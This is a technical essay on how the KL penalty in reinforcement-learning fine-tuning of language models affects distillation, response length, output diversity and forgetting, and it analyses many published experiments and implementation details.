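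The dense signal can make learning very fast. Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. It then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, which matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. The comparison leaves out the training that produced the teacher, and a teacher that started as the same model is unusually easy to match. It still shows that a KL term can provide a lot of useful information when it pulls the model toward a better one. A penalty toward the starting model also gives a signal at every token, and that signal is just as dense, but it contains no information about how to improve.

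Thinking Machines Lab scored each token only by its own log-ratio, because including those of later tokens had not improved performance. In one of its examples, the student is asked how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the problem as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalize the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the text before it.

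Ignoring later tokens does less harm in distillation than in ordinary penalized training. If the student can match its one teacher at every token, doing so makes every KL term zero, so dropping the later terms doesn't change the optimum. With several teachers, dropping them can change it. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the best next-token distribution then depends on the possible continuations as well as on the teachers' probabilities for the current token. The same is true when a task reward is combined with a reference model, as the example with A and B showed.

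The teacher's scores can also become less useful as the response goes on. Zhou and colleagues had a teacher finish mathematics solutions that a weaker student had begun. The teacher alone was right 65.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 62.7% when it continued after 100 of the student's tokens and 51.8% after 300, close to the student's own 51.0%. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists such unreliable feedback and added noise as risks of including later log-ratios.

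Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low KL always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* why this offers limited protection. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's responses reached the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

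The training loss had converged normally. Even before training, the teacher gave higher scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses, and the student learned to produce more of them. Its accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Excluding responses that hit the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Supervised training before distillation also helped because the student started with better responses.

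In an example from Fu and colleagues, once a student has begun to repeat itself, the teacher also assigns high probability to further repetition, so the repeated tokens have log-ratios close to zero and receive almost no penalty. An ordinary reference model should have the same weakness. Cui and colleagues also penalized divergence from the initial student, with β = 0.001, but this did not prevent the collapse. The same weakness may help explain why a KL penalty did not stop the third ProRL run from ending in repeated answers.

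## Response length

The KL penalty is a sum over tokens, so it can be much larger for a long response than for a short one with the same average drift per token. Suppose β = 0.05, the log-ratio averages 0.01 nats per token, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The penalty is 0.05 for a 100-token response and 5 for a 10,000-token response, which is five times the reward for a correct answer. If the code averages the log-ratios instead of adding them, the penalty is 0.0005 for both responses.

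### What the sum charges for

Summing the penalty over tokens does not in itself penalize length. At the optimum π*, a response's total log-ratio is r/β − log Z, which does not include length, so a correct answer of 100 tokens and another of 10,000 to the same prompt have the same total log-ratio. A long response is penalized more when the policy has also drifted on tokens that don't affect the reward, for example through a small change of style repeated in every sentence. The policy can reduce that penalty by undoing the drift or by ending the response sooner.

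A policy can change when it stops without adding much KL. Suppose the reference model ends its response with probability 1/500 at every token, and so averages 500 tokens. A policy that halves this probability and changes nothing else averages 1,000 tokens, with a KL of only 0.31 nats per response. Averaging 5,000 tokens gives a KL of 6.7 nats, which is a penalty of 0.007 units of reward at β = 0.001. Real response lengths usually vary less than in this example, so a similar shift produces a larger KL. Still, a small penalty probably restricts length mainly by penalizing changes in what the model writes, such as a new habit of rechecking its work, and less by penalizing changes in when it stops.

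### Sums and averages

The table applies three common ways of aggregating a penalty in the reward to a batch of two responses, with β = 0.05 and a drift of 0.01 nats per token.

| Aggregation | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the response | 0.05 | 5 | Steady drift makes long responses expensive |
| Mean over the response | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | Tokens close to the reference dilute the penalty |
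| Sum divided by the batch's average length | 0.00001 | 0.001 | As for the sum, but the penalty weakens as responses grow |

Averaging the KL penalty over the response's tokens creates an incentive to pad. If ten tokens in a 100-token response have log-ratios of 2 and the rest have log-ratios of zero, the mean is 0.2. Adding 900 more tokens with log-ratios of zero lowers the mean to 0.02 but leaves the sum at 20 nats.

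When the penalty is in the loss, dividing by length changes only how strongly it acts on each token. Averaging within each response gives a token in the short response 100 times the weight of one in the long response, while averaging over all tokens in the batch gives them equal weight. The penalty moves the policy's probability of stopping toward the reference model's at each position, but it does not penalize the policy for the later log-ratios that result from continuing.

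### When extra tokens earn a reward

Under k1, a token with a negative log-ratio adds to the reward, so adding tokens that are more likely under the reference model than under the policy can raise a response's reward. For example, ten tokens with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference add 0.46 at β = 0.05. If the code samples from the policy itself, adding tokens can't raise the reward this way on average, because the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. It can when the code samples from one distribution and computes the log-ratios from another.

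A forced minimum length can turn the KL penalty into a reward, because it forbids the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the reference model gives that token probability 0.01 and the policy raises it to 0.9, keeping the relative probabilities of the other tokens the same. The sampled text does not change, but every forced token now has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.99) = −2.29. At β = 0.05, twenty such tokens add 2.29 to the reward, more than a correct answer does. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* also warns about minimum lengths, but it describes the policy as lowering the end token's probability, which would make these log-ratios slightly positive.

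Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, leaves a similar loophole. If two tokens each have probability 0.45 under the reference model and 0.2 under the policy, sampling with k = 2 picks each token half the time from either model, yet every sampled token has a log-ratio of −0.81. The FAQ recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length, because such a bug may be easier for a policy to exploit than the reward.

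Training code pads short responses to a common length, then masks the padding out of the calculation. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, advise against using the end-of-text token as padding, because the mask then also hides the real end-of-text token during supervised training and the model doesn't learn to stop.

The KL sum can also turn negative if the mask leaves out the end token. Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.002 at each token and the policy with probability 0.01, which shortens the average response from 500 tokens to 100. The end token contributes 1.61 nats and the other tokens together contribute −0.80 on average, so the true KL is 0.81. Without the end token, the measured KL is −0.80 on average, and the penalty rewards the policy for stopping early.

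Other implementations keep sampling after the response has ended. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how OpenAI's original code for training on human preferences always sampled 24 tokens in its style tasks, even after an end-of-text token, and cut the text before scoring it. If the KL penalty covers all 24 tokens, a shorter response is penalized on just as many tokens as a longer one, including tokens that the reward model never receives.

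A persistently negative reading is therefore a reason to check the sampling code before changing β. In the forum post *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports a reading of −5,529.82 and says that setting a minimum length, which is itself a known cause of negative readings, did not help. The user's log also shows an average probability ratio above 10^15, so numerical failure probably contributed. Hugging Face also suggests that overly large optimizer steps may lead to negative readings. Such steps can make the estimate wrong on reused samples, but they can't make the KL itself negative.

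A positive summed KL is also hard to interpret without the response length. In two overoptimized runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues measured summed KLs of about 50 and 85 nats over at most 53 tokens. The policy had begun to write summaries without spaces between words. The same 50 nats spread over 10,000 tokens would average only 0.005 nats per token.

### Length as a route to reward

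In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied why RLHF makes answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences between chat replies (RLCD). They then raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. They also replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The table gives the average length in tokens.

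| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Reward model, coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward model, coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Length score, with penalty | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Length score, no penalty | 167 | 248 | 163 |

Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training to separate the effect of length from other improvements. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

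The stronger penalty removed most of the added length on WebGPT, but it did not redirect training toward other qualities. The total reward gain there fell from 0.82 to 0.20, while the gain among responses of similar length went from 0.02 to 0.03. The penalty seems to have limited how much the model raised its reward by writing longer responses. Simulated judges preferred the strongly penalized models to the standard ones only 43–45% of the time on the three datasets. On RLCD, tripling the KL coefficient did not shorten responses.

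The penalty does better when the length score is the reward. Judges preferred models trained with the penalty to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, close to the results with a real reward model. Without the penalty, the figures were 53%, 58% and 51%, even though the WebGPT and RLCD responses were much longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. That is plausible for the start of a repetition, but the distillation experiments in the previous section suggest that the penalty nearly vanishes once a loop has started.

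Rafailov and colleagues found a related pattern in their direct alignment experiments. At every model size, a response's length alone explained more of the variation in its log-ratio when the KL budget was tighter. They suspect that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature available. If so, a tighter penalty could reduce the total change while increasing the share due to length.

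### Length growth in reasoning training

When a checker supplies the reward, responses often get longer as they improve. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without a KL penalty, and length and reward rose together at every size. Around step 680 of one run, reward, response length and the length of correct responses containing phrases such as "wait" or "recheck" all began to rise faster. In their ablation, described earlier, growth was greatest without a penalty.

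Other groups report effects in the same direction. *MT-R1-Zero* set β to zero because the penalty tended to restrict the range of lengths its translation models explored. Zhang and colleagues got longer responses and better scores with β = 0.0001 than with 0.001. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an ablation of Skywork-OR1 in which a KL loss pulled the policy back toward the reference model until the divergence was almost zero, and the policy's AIME score stopped improving.

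These comparisons don't separate any direct effect of the penalty on length from the effect of slower learning. If a model writes more as it learns to check its work, anything that delays this learning will also delay the growth in length.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies models rewarded for their own certainty, whose responses often collapse to very short ones during training. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 moderately slowed this collapse. In another setting, where responses ran to the maximum length without a penalty, adding one made them collapse to very short ones instead.

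*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) tests a direct length penalty on models that choose between a longer and a shorter grammatical construction. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty above zero made every run use only the shorter form. With a KL penalty, the preference for the shorter form rose more gradually as the length penalty increased. With neither penalty, the two forms were tied, and preferences ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. A KL penalty should break such a tie in favour of the reference model's usual choice.

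The penalty thus slows the growth of responses in some settings and their shrinkage in others. This is more consistent with the penalty pulling the model toward the reference model's behaviour than with it favouring short responses in general.

### Length effects from GRPO itself

GRPO can change response length even at β = 0. Its original objective averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. With an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a correct 100-token response and 0.001 in a correct 1,000-token response, so short correct responses are reinforced more strongly per token. Wrong responses have a negative advantage, so long ones are discouraged less per token. A model that is often wrong may therefore start writing longer responses for a reason unrelated to removing the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, whose recipe has no KL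 penalty, also drops the division by response length.

When the KL term is in the loss, GRPO divides both it and the reward term by the response length. The balance between reward and penalty on each token stays the same, but each token in a long response has less influence on the update.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can add another length effect. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) uses a reward that penalizes correct answers for length, with a weight α. If every answer in a group is correct and the penalties are spread evenly between 0 and α, the mean reward is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer then gets an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), regardless of α. In the paper's ablation, this normalization quickly shortened responses and sharply reduced accuracy.

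A summed KL penalty in the reward has the same problem in groups where every answer is correct, as the previous section showed. If the answers drift at a similar rate per token, the shortest answer gets the largest advantage, and researchers could mistakenly attribute the resulting drop in length to β.

### A controlled test of length

A controlled test would compare several values of β, including zero, with the same starting model, prompts, answer checker and number of updates per batch. It would remove both of GRPO's divisions and sample from the full distribution. Shah and colleagues used most of these controls but did not report response lengths.

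The maximum length and the treatment of unfinished responses would also have to stay the same. Huang and colleagues give a response without an end token a reward of −1, and *Magistral* (2025) describes a soft penalty that begins shortly before the maximum length. Either penalty could hide an effect of the KL penalty on length.

A second set of runs would test aggregation by comparing the sum of the per-token KL penalties with their mean, with β chosen so that the two match at the starting model's average response length. Any later difference would then come from how each penalty changes with response length.

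The comparison should match penalized and unpenalized runs on accuracy as well as on number of steps, and it should measure correct and incorrect responses separately. If response lengths are the same at equal accuracy, the penalty has only slowed learning. If they still differ, two more runs could include the penalty in the loss, one applying it to every token and the other to every token except the end-of-text token. The difference in length between these two runs would show how much of the effect comes from penalizing the end-of-text token.

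## Entropy and diversity

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so it might seem to protect the variety of a model's answers. To find the bonus, write the divergence as a difference between two averages over the policy's responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π] − E_π[log π_ref]

The policy's entropy, H(π), is −E_π[log π]. Reversing the signs gives

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref]

The entropy term favours variety. The other term favours text that the reference model was already likely to produce.

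### When the two terms conflict

Suppose the reference model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time.

| Policy | Entropy | Average log π_ref | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.693 | −1.204 | 0.511 |

The even split has the highest entropy, but its penalty is nearly five times that of a policy that never answers B. If training started from the even split with no reward, the penalty would cut the entropy by more than half. The penalty is a pure entropy bonus only when the reference model is uniform, because only then is the second term the same for every policy.

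The penalty can also hold entropy down when training starts at the reference model. Suppose that model gives one wrong answer a probability of 90% and each of ten correct answers 1%, so its entropy is 0.56 nats. Removing the wrong answer would raise the entropy to 2.30 nats, and a strong penalty prevents part of that rise.

### What full support guarantees

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them, both with a KL penalty and a separate entropy bonus. The paper argues from the identity above that a policy's output cannot shrink to one or a few answers (mode collapse) if the reference model gives every possible output a positive probability (full support).

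A softmax gives every token a positive probability even at β = 0, so how much probability π* leaves on an answer matters more than the fact that it never drops one completely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, π* keeps at least exp(−1/β) of each response's reference probability, which is one part in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and one part in 10^434 at β = 0.001. Large losses of variety also incur only a small penalty. A policy that drops half of what the reference model would produce, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a KL of 0.69 nats, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of 0.0007 units of reward.

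The separate entropy bonus helps more. With a bonus coefficient c, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+c)) · exp(r(y)/(β+c))

Suppose the reference model favors one of two equally rewarded answers by 100 to 1. The KL penalty alone leaves that ratio unchanged in the optimal policy. Adding an entropy bonus whose coefficient c equals the KL coefficient β reduces it to 10 to 1.

### A target that is already narrow

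Researchers often call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. If a single bell curve approximates a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts it on one peak and minimizing forward KL spreads it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) point out that this contrast depends on the curve being too simple to fit both peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match the whole target with either divergence, so they ask whether the target itself is diverse, meaning that every high-reward answer has a high probability.

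When β is small, the optimal policy π* usually has low diversity because it turns reward differences into exponential differences in probability. Two answers that are equally likely under the reference model stay within a factor of ten of each other under π* only if their rewards differ by less than 2.3β. At β = 0.001, that limit is 0.0023, which is probably smaller than the noise in a learned reward model's scores.

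When solutions have equal rewards, π* keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model at every β. If one correct solution starts out 1,000 times as likely as another, a hundred correct samples from π* will miss the rarer one about 90% of the time. Calling this collapse is a little misleading, since π* is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference model. The objective does not favor correcting an existing imbalance.

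Penalizing forward KL from the reference model doesn't correct the imbalance either. It leaves lower-reward answers more probability than reverse KL does, but a small β still produces a narrow target distribution. With two answers equally likely under the reference model, rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001, the second answer keeps only 0.5% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so it may not produce the mass-covering behavior usually expected of forward KL.

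*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes GRPO's loss of variety to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. Its remedy approximates forward KL minimization toward a target built from each group of sampled responses, rather than adding a forward KL penalty toward the reference model. The two papers therefore differ more on the cause of collapse than on whether such a penalty would fix it.

### Changing the reward to even out the target

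GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer in the batch with the highest reference probability. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every good answer y gets

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Putting r̄ into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). The earlier example had one wrong answer and two correct ones, B and C. B was three times as likely as C. B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, C's reward rises to 1.11, and the target becomes an even split between B and C.

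The entropy identity explains why this works. For good answers, the change cancels the part of the penalty that favours text likely under the reference model, so only the entropy bonus affects how the model spreads probability among those answers.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run across several values of β ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Many of the MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and were just as accurate.

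In the second experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from a reward model's scores for its responses to chat prompts. The table gives results on a separate test set, scored by a different reward model. RLOO is an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
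|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the test reward and the variety of wording, but the variety of meaning fell under every method. The standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version's gain looks larger than noise. In a third experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established method, but did not clearly increase their structural variety.

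Longer text has a lower probability under the reference model, so MARA gives a longer correct answer a larger bonus. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5, 200 extra tokens add 0.1 to the reward at β = 0.001. A target that gives all correct texts equal probability may therefore favour long and odd ones.

### Collapse before training reaches the target

The experiment with 1 and 2 shows more collapse than the target π* predicts. Most runs settled on 1, the answer the base model preferred, but π* would have kept both answers in the base model's proportions. It also can't explain a run that settles on 2.

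Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find a cause in the maximization of expected reward itself. For a softmax over outcomes with probabilities p_i and advantages a_i, exact gradient ascent on expected reward gives

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains probability faster because its update scales with its current probability. This widens the gap between them and speeds up the more common outcome's next gain.

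This feedback raised the ratio of B to C from 3 to 24 in the earlier calculation without a penalty. The ratio reaches 232 by the time 99.99% of answers are correct. The growth slows down because the advantages of B and C shrink as wrong answers disappear, so Sinha and colleagues' description of it as exponential is too strong for this example.

They also say that KL regularization only opposes the pressure toward collapse. In the exact theory it does more, because any positive β restores the three-to-one ratio at the optimum. But the correction is slow when β is small. When the run above reaches 99% accuracy, the reward pushes the ratio up about 44 times as hard as a penalty with β = 0.001 would pull it back. Over a run of ordinary length, a small penalty therefore slows the collapse only slightly.

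Sinha and colleagues remove the feedback by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. If six of eight responses reach outcome B and two reach C, all with a reward of 1, each B response gets 8/6 ≈ 1.33 and each C response gets 4, so each outcome contributes a total of 8. In theory, the final probability of each outcome becomes proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes become equally likely.

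The method was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers. All runs included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained model produced. FlowRL is another method designed to match a distribution of rewards.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
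| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large, but the result for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. The method also depends on counting outcomes, but two long proofs are almost never identical. If the code counts only final answers, a problem with one correct answer has no variety to preserve.

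A longer version of the two-number experiment could help decide between the target view and the brake view. After a run has collapsed, the researchers would continue training at the same β, with enough samples that the missing answer still appears. If the target view is right, the proportions of 1 and 2 should eventually return to the base model's. If they don't return within any practical amount of training, the target is a poor guide to how varied the model's answers will be.

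### A stronger penalty with less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a larger β preserves variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with the penalty in the reward and the initial supervised model as the reference. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries and measured how much they varied in word sequences, meaning and logical content.

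At β = 0.05, reinforcement learning greatly reduced the first two kinds of variety among summaries of the same post. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but much less so. Logical variety hardly changed.

Kirk and colleagues then tried KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Larger values produced less varied and generally worse summaries. This is hard to reconcile with either the target view or the brake view, because the supervised model was more varied than the RL-trained one, and a strong enough penalty should keep the policy near the supervised model.

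Optimization may explain this result. The training code standardized the advantages, so the updates did not necessarily become smaller as the penalty grew. At a large β, noise in the log-ratios could have caused much of the policy's movement. This explanation is speculative, and the experiment covers a single task with an older training setup. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a larger β will produce more varied text.

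### Entropy loss in reasoning training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured entropy while training 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. By default they set the reference KL coefficient to zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. One formula fitted the relation between validation performance R and average token entropy H:

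R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The formula predicts a maximum performance of b − a, reached when entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted final mathematics performance with an average error of 0.5 percentage points. Cui and colleagues caution that other models, and training on older samples, can show different patterns.

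They trace the loss of entropy to which tokens training reinforces. For a softmax policy, a small change Δz in the tokens' scores changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

Here Cov is the covariance over tokens drawn from the policy. Reinforcing tokens that are already likely makes the covariance positive and lowers the entropy, while reinforcing rare tokens raises the entropy. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

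Ordinary entropy regularization did not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues got better results with a method called KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the largest covariance. This penalty replaces the step control in PPO, so it measures distance from π_old rather than from the reference model. verl's *Recipe*, documentation for a widely used training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion. The larger model gained 15.0 points on the 2024 AIME and 14.6 on the 2025 AIME.

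These results support the view that the standard penalty is dispensable, since a developer can slow entropy loss without a fixed reference model. They don't show what an ordinary penalty would have done at each β. Preserving entropy also doesn't guarantee useful variety, because a model can vary its wording while always using the same method. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a less reliable guide to whether they are right.

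### Other divergences and pass@k

Loss of variety can lower pass@k, the chance of success within k attempts, even as accuracy rises. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has an average pass@16 of 99.7%. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, its accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but its average pass@16 falls to 50%.

The target view does not predict such a fall on the training problems. With a right-or-wrong reward, π* raises the chance of success on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A fall on the training problems means training has not reached π*. On new problems, it could also mean the changes generalize badly.

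Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL and test alternatives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on another query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most probable token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

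| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did, and better than training without a penalty. This contradicts the paper's claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety, at least on the kind of task used in training. On other kinds of task, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were clearly better than reverse KL, which had the worst mathematics score of all.

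But the comparison changes more than the divergence. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the initial model. In the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon runs, prompts with at least six correct answers got no reward, and the loss instead pulled the model toward the initial model's correct answers. The harder prompts got a reward and no penalty. The forward KL version therefore mixes reinforcement learning with supervised training on the initial model's correct answers.

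The results also depend on which prompts receive the divergence loss. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon loss to all prompts, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the initial model's score, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%. When they applied the loss only to prompts with eight correct answers out of eight, which made up 8% of the data, pass@16 was 73.5% and greedy accuracy was 61.4%. A fair comparison of the divergences would also apply reverse KL only to these easy prompts.

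The effect also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the Llama model's average pass@k fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL.

On Bird, the reverse KL result fits the view of the penalty as a brake, since it reduced the loss of pass@16 without preventing it. The stronger results elsewhere suggest that an anchor can do more than slow training down if it keeps reinforcing correct answers the model could already give. *SAGE* takes a related approach by changing the anchor instead of removing it. Where several solution paths look plausible, it encourages the less common ones, and it keeps the KL term as a safeguard against exploiting flaws in the reward.

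## Whether the base model's abilities and behaviour survive

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. Preventing it was the original reason for the KL penalty. A correlation between forgetting and drift from the base model doesn't show that penalizing drift will preserve those abilities. A proper test compares penalized and unpenalized runs that have learned the new task equally well. Even if the penalized runs forget less, the penalty might only slow forgetting, in which case a longer run would lose the abilities anyway.

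### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some on worked answers and some with GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their old abilities.

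To find out why, they used a small image network that they could train to convergence. They first trained it to recognize both clothing and digits, then trained it further on digits alone. In the digit task, ParityMNIST, an answer is correct if it and the digit in the image are both even or both odd. Many different policies are therefore perfectly accurate, and some are much further from the starting network than others.

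When forgetting on the clothing images was plotted against KL(π_ref‖π) on the digit images, reinforcement learning and supervised runs fell on the same curve, including supervised runs with two different sets of labels. A quadratic in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence in the standard penalty, explained 93%, and no measure of how far the weights had moved explained more than 58%. For the language models, KL(π_ref‖π) explained 71%.

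In a control experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised learning to train a network on the outputs of another that had learned by reinforcement learning. Both networks had the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, so the trade-off depended on the policy learned rather than on the training algorithm.

KL(π_ref‖π) is also the divergence whose token-level gradient GRPO follows when k3 is in the loss. By this measure, GRPO's supposed bug makes it penalize the slightly better predictor of forgetting. But the difference between 93% and 96% is small, and a good predictor of forgetting isn't necessarily the best quantity to penalize.

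In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in language models, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π_ref‖π) and forgetting across models, tasks and training methods. The table shows some of their results for Llama models with 1 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.5 billion. Each cell gives the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

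| Model and new task | Supervised, initial model's correct answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 34.6 (KL 39.3) | 28.9 (KL 48.4) | 0.3 (KL 4.1) |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.3 (KL 796.7) | 24.2 (KL 1,254.7) | −0.6 (KL 70.6) |
| Qwen, MMLU | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) |
| Qwen, Countdown | 19.5 (KL 896.1) | 29.5 (KL 846.6) | 0.9 (KL 34.9) |

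In each row, GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot the least. But of the two supervised runs, the one with the larger KL forgot less in all four rows, though it forgot more on a third task, following instructions. KL is an even worse guide to forgetting across tasks, where one run lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 and another lost nothing at 70.6. Response length may explain part of this, since a KL summed over tokens grows with the number of tokens. Measured KL therefore separates reinforcement learning from supervised training on the same task, but no single KL value marks where forgetting starts.

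### Sampling from the model's own outputs

Chen and colleagues also compared GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The trade-off between gains on the new task and losses on others was similar in both cases, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

The penalty therefore can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. It's harder to say whether the penalty helps when reinforcement learning does cause forgetting, because most of these runs had almost none to prevent. With the penalty, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 3.4 points on other tasks after instruction training and improved slightly after training on MMLU or Countdown. Supervised training on a larger model's answers lowered its score by 27.8 to 38.5 points. The penalty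 changed the trade-off only in the setting where GRPO caused the most forgetting.

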